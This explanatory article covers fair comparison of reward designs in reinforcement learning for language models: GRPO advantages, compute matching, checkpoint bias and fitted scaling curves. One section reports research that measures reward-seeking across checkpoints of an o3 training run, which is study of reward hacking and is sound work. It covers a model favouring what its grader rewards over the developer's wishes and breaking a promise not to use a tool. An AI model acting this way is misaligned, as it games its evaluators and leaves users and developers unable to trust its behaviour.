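# Comparing reward designs fairly in reinforcement learning for language models

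## What does it mean to compare two reward designs fairly?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after pretraining and often after some fine-tuning on example answers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The model that a reinforcement learning run starts from is called the base model of that run, whether or not it has been fine-tuned. The reward design is the rule that turns each of the model's answers into the number that training increases. For a maths problem with a known solution, a program called the verifier can simply compare the model's final answer with the solution and return 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. Researchers call training on scores that a program can check reinforcement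 learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

The usual evidence for a new reward design is a benchmark score. A team trains a model with the new reward, sees the score rise and credits the reward. Whether that inference holds depends on which model the team compares it with, and on what else differed between the two models.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as maths problems. The model generates several answers to each prompt, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The reward design assigns each rollout a number, and the training algorithm converts these numbers into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout scored than its group. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable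 and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model generates the rollouts for the next step.

A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older algorithm PPO relies on a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward instead:

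> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so one reward is 0.75 above the mean and three are 0.25 below it. The average squared deviation is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its deviation divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for the correct rollout and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) define the advantage this way in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Code that divides by 3 instead of 4 when averaging the squared deviations gives +1.50 and −0.50, so even this divisor has to match between two runs.

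In standard GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so when an answer goes wrong at the end, its correct early steps become less probable along with the mistake. If all rollouts in a group score the same, whether all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Only relative scores count, and GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, so a reward of 10 for a correct answer trains the model just as a reward of 1 does (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator). This division also gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. For example, a single success among eight rollouts has an advantage of +2.65, while four successes among eight have an advantage of +1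 each.

### Kinds of reward

The most basic design is all-or-nothing correctness. One problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, has the answer 117. A rollout that ends in 117 scores 1, and one that ends in 116 scores 0.

A partial-credit reward gives some score to an attempt that only partly succeeds. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs and compared an all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests that a program passes. A program that passes 7 of 10 tests scores 0 under the first and 0.7 under the second. Partial credit is attractive on hard problems because, when no rollout in a group passes every test, the all-or-nothing reward is 0 for all of them and produces no update. *Agnostics* (2025), also on code, reports a coarser version that gives 1 for passing all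 tests and 0.2 for a program that gives wrong output but runs without an error.

A format bonus rewards the form of an answer, even when the answer is wrong. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1.0 for a correct answer and a further 0.1 for good formatting, so a wrong but well-formatted answer still scores 0.1. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which can make this small bonus count as much as correctness. If all four rollouts in a group are wrong and one is well formatted, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0, and the well-formatted one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives format more weight in the reward itself, which is the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a score for placing the reasoning between designated tags.

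A length penalty lowers the reward for long answers. For example, a rule might subtract 0.2 from the reward for any answer over 8,000 tokens, so a correct answer of 9,000 tokens would earn 0.8 instead of 1. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists such penalties among the common ways of shaping a reward, along with format rewards and rules that make the credit for a correct answer depend on its length.

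Process rewards score the steps within an answer. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests one that cuts each rollout at five fixed positions and has the model write several continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates how promising the rollout is at that point. If 1 of 4 continuations succeeds before a segment and 3 of 4 succeed after it, the segment's reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The weight in the update therefore varies along the answer, whereas GRPO with only a final-answer reward weights the whole answer equally.

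A learned reward model can supply the score when no program can check the answer. Developers train such a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. If one poem scores 2.1 and another 0.4, the standard formula gives an 85% chance that a reader prefers the first. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rules for maths problems with a definite result and for programming problems with test cases, and a learned model for requests such as creative writing. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had found that large-scale training tends to exploit their errors.

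A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge, often another language model, checks one by one. An answer that meets three of five equally weighted criteria scores 0.6. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) built something close to this for the AIME problem that asks how many integer pairs satisfy an equation (the answer is 117). Their judge model gave partial credit for each of five intermediate results. They call this a process reward, but the distinction between process rewards and rubrics is loose.

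### From rewards to test scores

Researchers cannot compare two reward designs by the rewards each run collects, because each design has its own scale. A model that earns 0.8 under a rule with bonuses may solve fewer problems than one that earns 0.6 under a rule without them. Researchers need to test both models on the same problems, drawn from outside the training data, and score the answers the same way.

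The usual score is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Since a single sample per problem gives a rough estimate, researchers often sample k answers to each problem and report the average score, called avg@k. Singh and colleagues averaged 8 answers to each of 200 problems. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) averaged 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems and called the result mean@16.

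A different score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, one draws n answers, at least k of them, and counts the number c that are correct:

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With one correct answer among four, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 and pass@4 is 1. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.44 for pass@2, and Li and colleagues note that it systematically underestimates pass@k.

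### The quantity a comparison estimates

Suppose a team trains one base model for 200 steps with reward A and then, from the same starting weights, for 200 steps with reward B. On a common test the models trained with B are 2 percentage points ahead in pass@1 on average. Is B the better reward? (How much training 200 steps amounts to depends on the step. Singh and colleagues used 64 rollouts in each, Khatri and colleagues 768 and Li and colleagues 1,024.)

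What the team wants to know is the expected difference in outcome if it replaced reward A by reward B and kept everything else that it sets the same:

> effect = expected score with B at settings s − expected score with A at settings s

"Expected" means averaged over the randomness in training and testing, since a second run with the same reward would not end at exactly the same score. Statisticians call such a target quantity an estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues for stating it precisely, without reference to any statistical model, before considering how to estimate it.

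The definition is incomplete until someone names the outcome and the settings. Li and colleagues kept the number of steps (768), the batch size, the learning rate and the sampling temperature the same and changed only the reward. In their main configuration, the partial-credit reward finished 0.3 points ahead in pass@1 but 2.0 points behind in pass@16, so which reward did better depended on the score. They then repeated the comparison with another algorithm, RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation (rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 become +1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33). With RLOO, the partial-credit reward finished 0.2 points behind in pass@1. Both pass@1 differences are tiny and may well be noise, but they estimate different quantities, because each is the effect of the reward under a particular algorithm.

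Papers often report something other than this effect, such as the gain over the base model. If the base model in the running example scored 40%, the runs with A 47% and the runs with B 49%, then B "improved the model by 9 points", but 7 of those points would have come with A as well. *DeepSeekMath* reports a rise from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark after GRPO training. That is good evidence that the whole run helped, but it doesn't show how another reward would have done. A control arm (an arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares) can help narrow down what caused a gain. *LoopRPT* (2026), on a training method for models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, includes controls that change only the training objective and keep the starting weights, data, number of steps and schedule. In one control, the model kept predicting the next token on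 the same maths text and its scores on general benchmarks stayed flat, so the extra pass over the text did not produce the improvement.

The other substitute is the gap between two published systems. Khatri and colleagues compared several complete training recipes, including those of DeepSeek and Mistral, by fitting a curve to each run and reading off its asymptote, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows. This helps someone choose a whole recipe, but it cannot isolate the effect of the reward because the recipes differ in so many other ways. In the same work, switching to higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61 with no change to the reward. That increase is more than four times the 2 points in the running example. Liu and colleagues attribute the field's contradictory advice to such differences in settings, training data and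 starting models. For instance, some papers recommend dividing advantages by the standard deviation, while others recommend against it.

### Settings and consequences

"Everything else that it sets" covers a team's choices, such as the base model, the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt, the learning rate and the maximum answer length. It excludes outcomes that nobody sets, such as how long the answers turn out to be. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the average answer grew longer during training, although the reward covered only accuracy and format.

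Suppose that answers in arm B are longer than in arm A, and that the extra reasoning helps the model solve more problems. Length is then part of how B works. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator, because it lies on the path from cause to outcome. A confound is something other than the reward that differs between the arms and could explain the result, such as a higher learning rate in arm B. A fair comparison has to remove confounds, but removing a mediator changes the question from "what happens if we switch to B?" to "what would happen if we switched to B and answers stayed the same length?"

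Sometimes the second question is the right one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examines a benchmark in which a language model judges whether the tested model or a baseline answered an instruction better. The judge favoured long answers. Just telling one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. This correction made sense because length swayed the judge with little regard to content. The case for removing the effect of length is much weaker when a verifier checks only the final answer to a maths problem, because it gives no credit for length as such, unless the cost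 of long answers is a concern.

It may also be impossible to answer the equal-length question from the data. As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains, the correction needs both long and short answers from every model. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the data don't show how good its answers would be at the baseline's length. Capping answer length in both arms does not solve this. The effect of B under the cap is well defined because the experimenter sets the cap, but answers below the cap can still differ in length, and the cap will cut off more answers in the wordier arm.

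In the running example, the 2-point gap estimates the full effect of switching from A to B, including any effect of longer answers, as long as no confound differs between the arms and the gap is larger than chance in training and testing would produce. Compute is harder to classify because the team fixed the number of steps at 200, but the reward can change how much computation each step uses.

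## Are two runs with equal training steps equally trained?

Two runs of 200 steps update the weights the same number of times, but they may learn from different numbers of answers, generate different amounts of text and occupy the hardware for different lengths of time. The number of answers per step varies widely between papers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also trained for 200 steps, but each step drew 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, for a total of 8,192 rollouts. That is 128 times as many per step as Singh and colleagues used. The two arms of one experiment usually share a batch size, so they learn from the same number of rollouts, but a reward can change how much work each rollout takes.

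In the running example, the models trained for 200 steps with rewards A and B score 47% and 49%. Suppose that each step has 768 rollouts, and that answers average 4,000 tokens in arm A and 6,000 in arm B. Both arms produce 153,600 rollouts, but A generates 614 million tokens and B 922 million. With B's token budget, arm A could have trained for 300 steps. If its score had risen to 48.5% in the extra 100 steps, B's lead would have shrunk from 2 points to 0.5. Both figures would be correct, the first for equal training steps and the second for equal generated tokens.

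### What each unit holds equal

A team can match its arms on at least six quantities.

| Equal in both arms | What can still differ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Tokens, time, and rollouts if the method resamples prompts | What happens if we swap the reward and leave our other settings alone? |
| Prompts | Answers per prompt, answer length, number of updates | Which reward gets more out of a limited stock of problems? |
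| Rollouts | Answer length, cost of scoring and updating | Which reward gets more out of a limited number of attempts? |
| Generated tokens | Work by other models, idle hardware | Which reward gets more out of the same amount of text? |
| GPU-hours | Updates, rollouts, tokens | Which reward gives the better model for the same bill? |
| KL divergence from the base model | Steps and compute | Which reward gains more for the same amount of change to the model? |

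When suitable problems are scarce, it makes sense to compare runs by the number of prompts they used. The number of rollouts matters most when scoring takes a lot of compute, for instance when a judge model has to read every answer.

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model's probabilities away from those of the base model:

> KL = average of ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the base model), over answers sampled from the trained model

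Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability 0.4 and the trained model with probability 0.8. If we distinguish only right from wrong answers, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.33. Matching runs on KL divergence suits a team that worries about side effects, because a model closer to its starting point has probably kept more of its other abilities. But it is a poor measure of effort, since one run may reach the same divergence in 50 steps and another in 500. A run that mostly changes the model's formatting habits also increases the divergence. Longer answers tend to increase it too, because the logarithm for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens.

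Generated tokens come close to measuring compute, since each one requires a pass through the model, but they miss whatever else a method runs. *VERPO* (2026) presents a method that adds guidance on individual tokens to the usual correctness reward. A slowly updated copy of the model processes each rollout again, with the right answer in its prompt, with a wrong one, and with neither. The differences between its predictions indicate which tokens to make more probable. On chemistry questions, with a model of 4 billion parameters and eight GPUs, a step took 82 seconds, against 48.5 seconds for plain GRPO. Yet the logged throughput implies that the two methods processed almost the same number of tokens per step, about 186,000 and 181,000. (The timings are rough. The timer for the copy's work alone reads 176 seconds, more than the whole step.)

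GPU-hours should reflect all of this, but they also reflect engineering quality. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating the GPUs that generate answers with the GPUs that update the model. Both reached similar final scores, but one did so faster because it left less hardware idle. When they tested a published recipe that keeps drawing prompts until a batch is full, some of their GPUs had to wait for others, so they gave that recipe a larger batch instead. A comparison in GPU-hours therefore requires the same hardware and code in both arms, and even then the result may not apply to a team with faster software.

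### How a step becomes more expensive

Longer answers take more compute to generate, and generation uses the largest share of a run's compute. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs only to generate answers and the other 16 to update the model.

Resampling is the other common reason. A group of rollouts with identical scores contributes nothing to a GRPO update, so some methods discard such groups and draw new prompts until the batch contains only mixed ones. This is called dynamic sampling. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of k rollouts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

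> 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

A group of 8 rollouts has a 99% chance of being mixed, with both successes and failures, when the success rate p is 0.5, but only a 34% chance when p is 0.95. In *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 300 steps on batches of 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per step. Under ordinary sampling, about 26% of the groups were mixed. Dynamic sampling, which fills each batch with 64 mixed groups, should therefore take about 512 / 0.26 = 1,970 rollouts per step. The reported total is close to that, at 0.63 million rollouts over 300 steps, or 2,100 per step. Ordinary sampling used 0.15 million, so dynamic sampling used about four times as many rollouts for the same number of steps. Token counts also differed between runs with equal rollouts. Another way of choosing prompts used the same 0.15 million rollouts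 as ordinary sampling but 0.45 billion tokens instead of 0.33 billion.

The paper's own method, SARA, saves rollouts by stopping some groups early. If the first n rollouts in a group of eight all have the same result, and nothing else is known about the problem, the chance that the full group will have mixed results is (8 − n)/9. After four identical results, the chance is 44%, just below the 45% cutoff, so SARA abandons the prompt and uses the remaining four rollouts elsewhere. This reduced the total to 0.49 million rollouts, and combining SARA with a method that predicts which prompts will be useful reduced it to 0.21 million.

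Nomand and colleagues ran every method for 300 steps and listed the number of rollouts each used next to its score, so readers can see how many rollouts the extra accuracy took. The accuracy figures call for caution. In one table, switching to SARA adds exactly 3.3 points on one test and exactly 4.6 on another under each of four training algorithms, and real training runs are hardly ever that regular. The rollout counts don't have this problem, and they agree with the simple calculation above.

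Resampling matters for reward comparisons because the reward affects which groups have mixed scores. If no rollout fully solves a hard programming problem, dynamic sampling discards the group under an all-or-nothing reward and samples another. Under a partial-credit reward, the scores probably differ, so the group stays. After 200 steps, the all-or-nothing run has therefore generated more rollouts and trained on an easier set of problems.

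### Equal steps or equal compute?

One reason to compare runs at equal steps is that any extra compute a reward requires is one of its effects. If reward B leads the model to reason for longer, and the longer reasoning helps, then a team that switches to B and keeps its settings will get a higher score and use more compute. A comparison at equal steps estimates the change in score that team would see. It also keeps the optimisation comparable, because both runs make the same number of updates with the same sequence of learning rates.

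The argument for comparing runs at equal compute is that a team with a fixed budget could use B's extra compute to train longer with A, use larger batches or sample more answers per prompt. If B's lead disappears once A receives the same compute, the lead may have come only from the extra training. Matching steps can also hide the main advantage of a reward that shortens answers, which is that each step uses less compute. Such a reward can trail at equal steps but lead at equal compute.

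Matching compute changes when training stops but still lets answer length differ between the two arms. Forcing the lengths to be equal would be a mistake, because answer length lies on the path from the reward to the score and is therefore a mediator. An experimenter can choose in advance to stop after 200 steps or after 4,000 GPU-hours, and each rule defines a legitimate effect of the reward. A paper is misleading when it measures one effect and claims the other, for example when it calls a reward "more efficient" based on a plot with steps on the horizontal axis.

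Reporting both takes little extra work, because a team that logs rollouts, tokens and GPU-hours along with the steps can plot the same test scores against any of them. One condition is that the learning rate stays constant. If it falls towards zero at the planned end of a run, a model taken from the middle has not had the final low-rate steps, so it will differ from a model whose run was planned to end there. Khatri and colleagues and *VERPO* both kept the rate constant after a short warm-up.

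### Comparing whole curves

Even at equal compute, a single comparison point can mislead, because the better arm early on may not be the better arm later. Khatri and colleagues built their study around this problem. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. They set aside 1,000 maths problems from a collection of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps they sampled 16 answers to each held-out problem and recorded the share of correct answers. To these points they fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

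> R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R is the score after C GPU-hours, R0 is the score at the start, and A is the asymptote, or ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain from R0 to A, because the fraction in the brackets is then 1. B sets how steeply the score climbs. At twice Cmid, a run with B = 1 has made 67% of its total gain and a run with B = 1.92 has made 79%.

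Khatri and colleagues excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because scores rose quickly and almost linearly during roughly the first pass through the training problems. To fit the remaining data, they tried ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of Cmid. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

Two of their fitted curves show how a ranking can flip. The arms differ in batch size, not in reward. With a batch of 768, A is 0.610, B is 1.92 and Cmid is 2,542 GPU-hours. With a batch of 2,048, A is 0.645, B is 1.70 and Cmid is 10,909. Assume that both start from R0 = 0.30. At 4,000 GPU-hours:

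> batch 768: 0.30 + 0.310 / (1 + (2542/4000)^1.92) = 0.30 + 0.310 / 1.42 = 0.52
>
> batch 2,048: 0.30 + 0.345 / (1 + (10909/4000)^1.70) = 0.30 + 0.345 / 6.50 = 0.35

The smaller batch leads by 17 points. At 50,000 GPU-hours the same formula gives 0.61 for the smaller batch and 0.62 for the larger one, and the curves cross at about 38,000. That 0.01 lead is small, but the ceilings differ by 0.035, more than the 0.02 margin that Khatri and colleagues allow for chance. They ran their first round of experiments at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so a team that kept whichever batch size scored higher at that point would have rejected the larger batch.

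A comparison at equal steps would have favoured the larger batch by giving it more compute. The longest run with the batch of 2,048 took 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, or 13.5 GPU-hours per step. In most of the smaller experiments, each of the first 1,000 or so steps took about 1.5 GPU-hours.

A reward could produce the same kind of crossing if it slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. In the study's closest case, Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on generated text from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, and Cmid rose from 2,542 to 11,272 while the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645. If a reward that lengthens answers has a similar effect, a short comparison at equal compute will make it look worse than it is.

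### How far to trust an extrapolated curve

Fitted curves might let a team compare ceilings without completing the runs. Khatri and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve to the first part of a run and then continuing the run. A fit to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted scores well up to 16,000, and a fit to the first 50,000 did so up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 predicted scores up to 45,000. These results support extrapolating to two or three times the compute used for the fit, but they are little evidence for extrapolating to ten times.

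The estimated ceiling depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, a sigmoid fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the scores levelled off. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 on the same points, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. Leaving out the points below 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the sigmoid's at 0.645.

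Curves of this kind don't predict collapses. The plain GRPO recipe in the study became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit. A curve fitted early would have shown a healthy run approaching its ceiling. This is a problem for reward comparisons because a new reward may itself make a run unstable.

The fits also describe held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. On outside benchmarks, runs with small batches stagnated early while their held-out scores kept rising. Cheng and colleagues found that how reliably fitted curves predict scores later in training depends on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. Their theory gives a reason to expect this, because it derives the sigmoid only as a local approximation to how training proceeds. A curve that extrapolates well in mathematics is therefore weak evidence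 that a similar curve will do so for coding or planning. Khatri and colleagues list dense rewards, which score more than the final answer, as future work. Their method should carry over to comparisons of rewards, as long as the curve tracks a common test score and not the reward. However, their evidence comes mostly from changes to the algorithm.

### What happens to a lead at equal compute

*VERPO* shows how much a result can change when methods are given equal compute instead of equal steps. Its tests cover questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, plus a task that requires calling software tools. In the headline comparison, both methods train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for 200 steps. The new method averages 56.57% and GRPO averages 47.51%, a lead of 9 points. A second comparison gives each method the compute that GRPO needs for 200 steps, about 10.6 GPU-hours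 per task. The new method completes only 94 steps on average with that compute, and its lead falls to 2.35 points (50.26% against 47.91%).

The drop can't all be attributed to compute, because the headline figures use each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training), while the second comparison uses the checkpoint nearest to the budget. The two comparisons also used separate runs, and GRPO's biology score was 42.38% in one set and 49.88% in the other. That 7.5-point difference is not very surprising with only 50 biology questions in the test, but it is three times the size of the compute-matched lead. The new method still scored higher on all five tasks at equal compute, which is better evidence than the average alone.

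Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) matched budgets in *Co-RL*, which compares rewards more directly. Neither of their two rewards needs an answer key. Under self-voting, a rollout scores 1 if it agrees with the most common answer among the model's own rollouts. Under cross-voting, it scores 1 if it agrees with the most common answer from a second model, which trains at the same time and is rewarded by the first model's answers in turn. Cross-voting trains two models, so it uses twice the training compute. To match this, Yang and colleagues also trained both models separately with self-voting, and they allowed eight samples per test question in either case. Cross-voting still did better, both for the individual models and when the two models voted together on the test. Without the matching, the second model's compute could have explained the result.

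### Picking the best checkpoint

The size of that lead depends on when training stops. In the main results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a version of cross-voting that also rephrases one model's questions led self-voting by 2.0 points for a Qwen model and 4.6 points for a Llama model. At the end of training, cross-voting led by about 22 points for both. By then, the self-voting runs had collapsed because wrong majority answers had reinforced themselves. It is fair to conclude both that cross-voting is a few points better and that self-voting eventually ruins the model, but a paper that reported only one score per arm would miss one of these findings.

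Many papers address this by reporting each arm's best checkpoint. That is reasonable if the checkpoint is chosen using separate validation problems, but choosing it using the test problems biases the score upwards. *VERPO* acknowledges this flaw in its headline figures, which give each run's highest score on the test questions at any point in training.

Reporting a run's best checkpoint score tends to overstate its true score, because the highest measurement is usually one that benefited from luck. Suppose a run has levelled off, so all its checkpoints are equally good, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the best of 4 scores will exceed the true score by 1.5 points, the best of 10 by 2.3 points and the best of 40 by 3.2 points. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and are tested on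 the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.

The bias would largely cancel if both arms had equally noisy scores and the same number of checkpoints. But if a team tests its own method every 5 steps and the baseline every 50, then over 200 steps it has 40 checkpoints to choose from for its own method and only 4 for the baseline. In this example, that gives the team's method a 1.7-point advantage, which is almost the entire lead in the running example. An arm with noisier scores also gains an advantage, even when both arms have the same number of checkpoints.

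Reporting a run's maximum score also hides any later collapse. In one baseline run in *VERPO*, the physics score peaked at 40.15% around step 100 and was zero from step 160 on. *VERPO* reports the peak in its results table but flags it and excludes it from the ranking. Without the flag, the run would have looked moderately successful.

It is safer to choose the stopping point before training or to average the last several checkpoints. Averaging helps because even a checkpoint chosen in advance can score high by chance. In a side experiment in *VERPO*, the score at step 200 was 65.09%, while the average over the 11 tests from step 150 to step 200 was 63.35%.

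### Behaviour changes with training length too

The amount of training also matters when a comparison of rewards measures behaviour rather than test scores, for instance whether a reward makes a model more inclined to please whatever grades it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking at several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Reward-seeking is a model's inclination to adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to observe directly because a model trying to please the grader and a model trying to help the user act alike as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

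Their solution was to set the two against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles and papers in which graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) while the developer's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. A second copy got documents that state the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the measure is the difference in how often they used comprehensions:

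> grader gap = rate when the grader favours comprehensions − rate when the grader favours for-loops

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to an open model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The trained model's gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

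In the o3 run, the grader gap trended upwards from the early to the late checkpoints. The gap stayed small throughout when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other. The pattern held for honesty as well as coding style. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and then could not finish its task without it. What the documents described as rewarded affected whether the model kept its promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

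This evidence comes from comparing stages of a single run, not different rewards. It still creates a problem for comparing rewards by the behaviour they produce, because an arm that trains for longer may show more reward-seeking even if both rewards encourage it equally. Matching the arms on accuracy would not help if one needed twice as many steps to reach the same score.

Compute may not be the right thing to hold equal, either. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A forum post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that the variety of training tasks is one such pressure. It bases this on a toy model in which sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. If this is right, two arms with the same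 GPU-hours can develop different habits because one was trained on a wider range of tasks. Using the same pool of prompts in both arms is not enough to prevent this under dynamic sampling, because the reward affects which prompts the model learns from.

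## What else changes when the reward changes?

Matching steps or compute fixes how long each arm trains, but the reward also affects what happens within each step. The reward influences the model only through the advantages, so a new reward can make every update larger or produce updates from prompts that previously gave none. These effects can change the test score even if the new reward is no better a measure of answer quality.

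### Rescaling a reward

GRPO's advantages don't depend on the overall scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them either, because the group mean rises by the same amount. Khatri and colleagues gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but under GRPO, rewards of 1 and 0 would have produced practically the same advantages.

The scale of the rewards matters in algorithms that subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. One correct answer among four then gets an advantage of +0.75 if rewards are 1 and 0, but +1.5 if they are +1 and −1. With plain gradient steps, doubling the advantage has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The effect is smaller with Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. Even with Adam, doubling the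 rewards halves the relative weight of the KL penalty, a term that many algorithms include to keep the model close to the base model.

If an algorithm doesn't subtract the mean reward, adding a constant to every reward also affects training. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella et al., 2026) removed parts of GRPO to see which ones it needs, training small models with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. One variant used the raw rewards in place of advantages. No answer then has a negative weight, so the model moves towards every answer that earns anything, including wrong ones in the right format. The effect of a constant added to all rewards would roughly cancel out over a very large number of samples, but with eight rollouts per prompt it adds a lot of noise. With this variant, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's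 average score on five English maths benchmarks fell from 32.8% to 30.9%, whereas GRPO raised it to 37.3%.

The number of rollouts per prompt also affects how much of a reward's detail is kept. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A partial-credit reward then only ranks the two rollouts. For example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.51 and 0.50.

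### How a small bonus gains full strength

A bonus differs from a change of scale because only some rollouts get it. When every answer in a group is wrong, a format bonus of 0.1 can count as much as correctness. If two of four wrong answers earn it, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for two right and two wrong answers.

| Group of four | Rewards | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without the division |
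|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, no bonus | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All wrong, two earn the bonus | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 |
| Two right, no bonus | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Two right, one right and one wrong answer earn the bonus | 1.1, 1, 0.1, 0 | +1.09, +0.90, −0.90, −1.09 | +0.55, +0.45, −0.45, −0.55 |

The bonus makes only a small adjustment when a group has both right and wrong answers, but when every answer is wrong, it is the only part of the reward that varies. Shrinking the bonus to 0.01 would not help in that case, because normalizing rewards within the group cancels the scaling factor.

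The formatting bonus also changes how many prompts produce an update. Suppose a model solves 5% of its attempts and formats half of them well, independently of correctness. With eight rollouts per prompt, a correctness reward differs within the group, and so produces an update, for 34% of prompts. Adding the bonus raises this to more than 99%, but in about 66% of all groups every answer is wrong, so those groups train the model only on formatting. Once the model formats every answer well, all rollouts receive the same bonus and it no longer affects the updates. A length penalty may continue to affect them throughout training, because answers still differ in length. In groups where every answer is correct, it can be the only source of updates.

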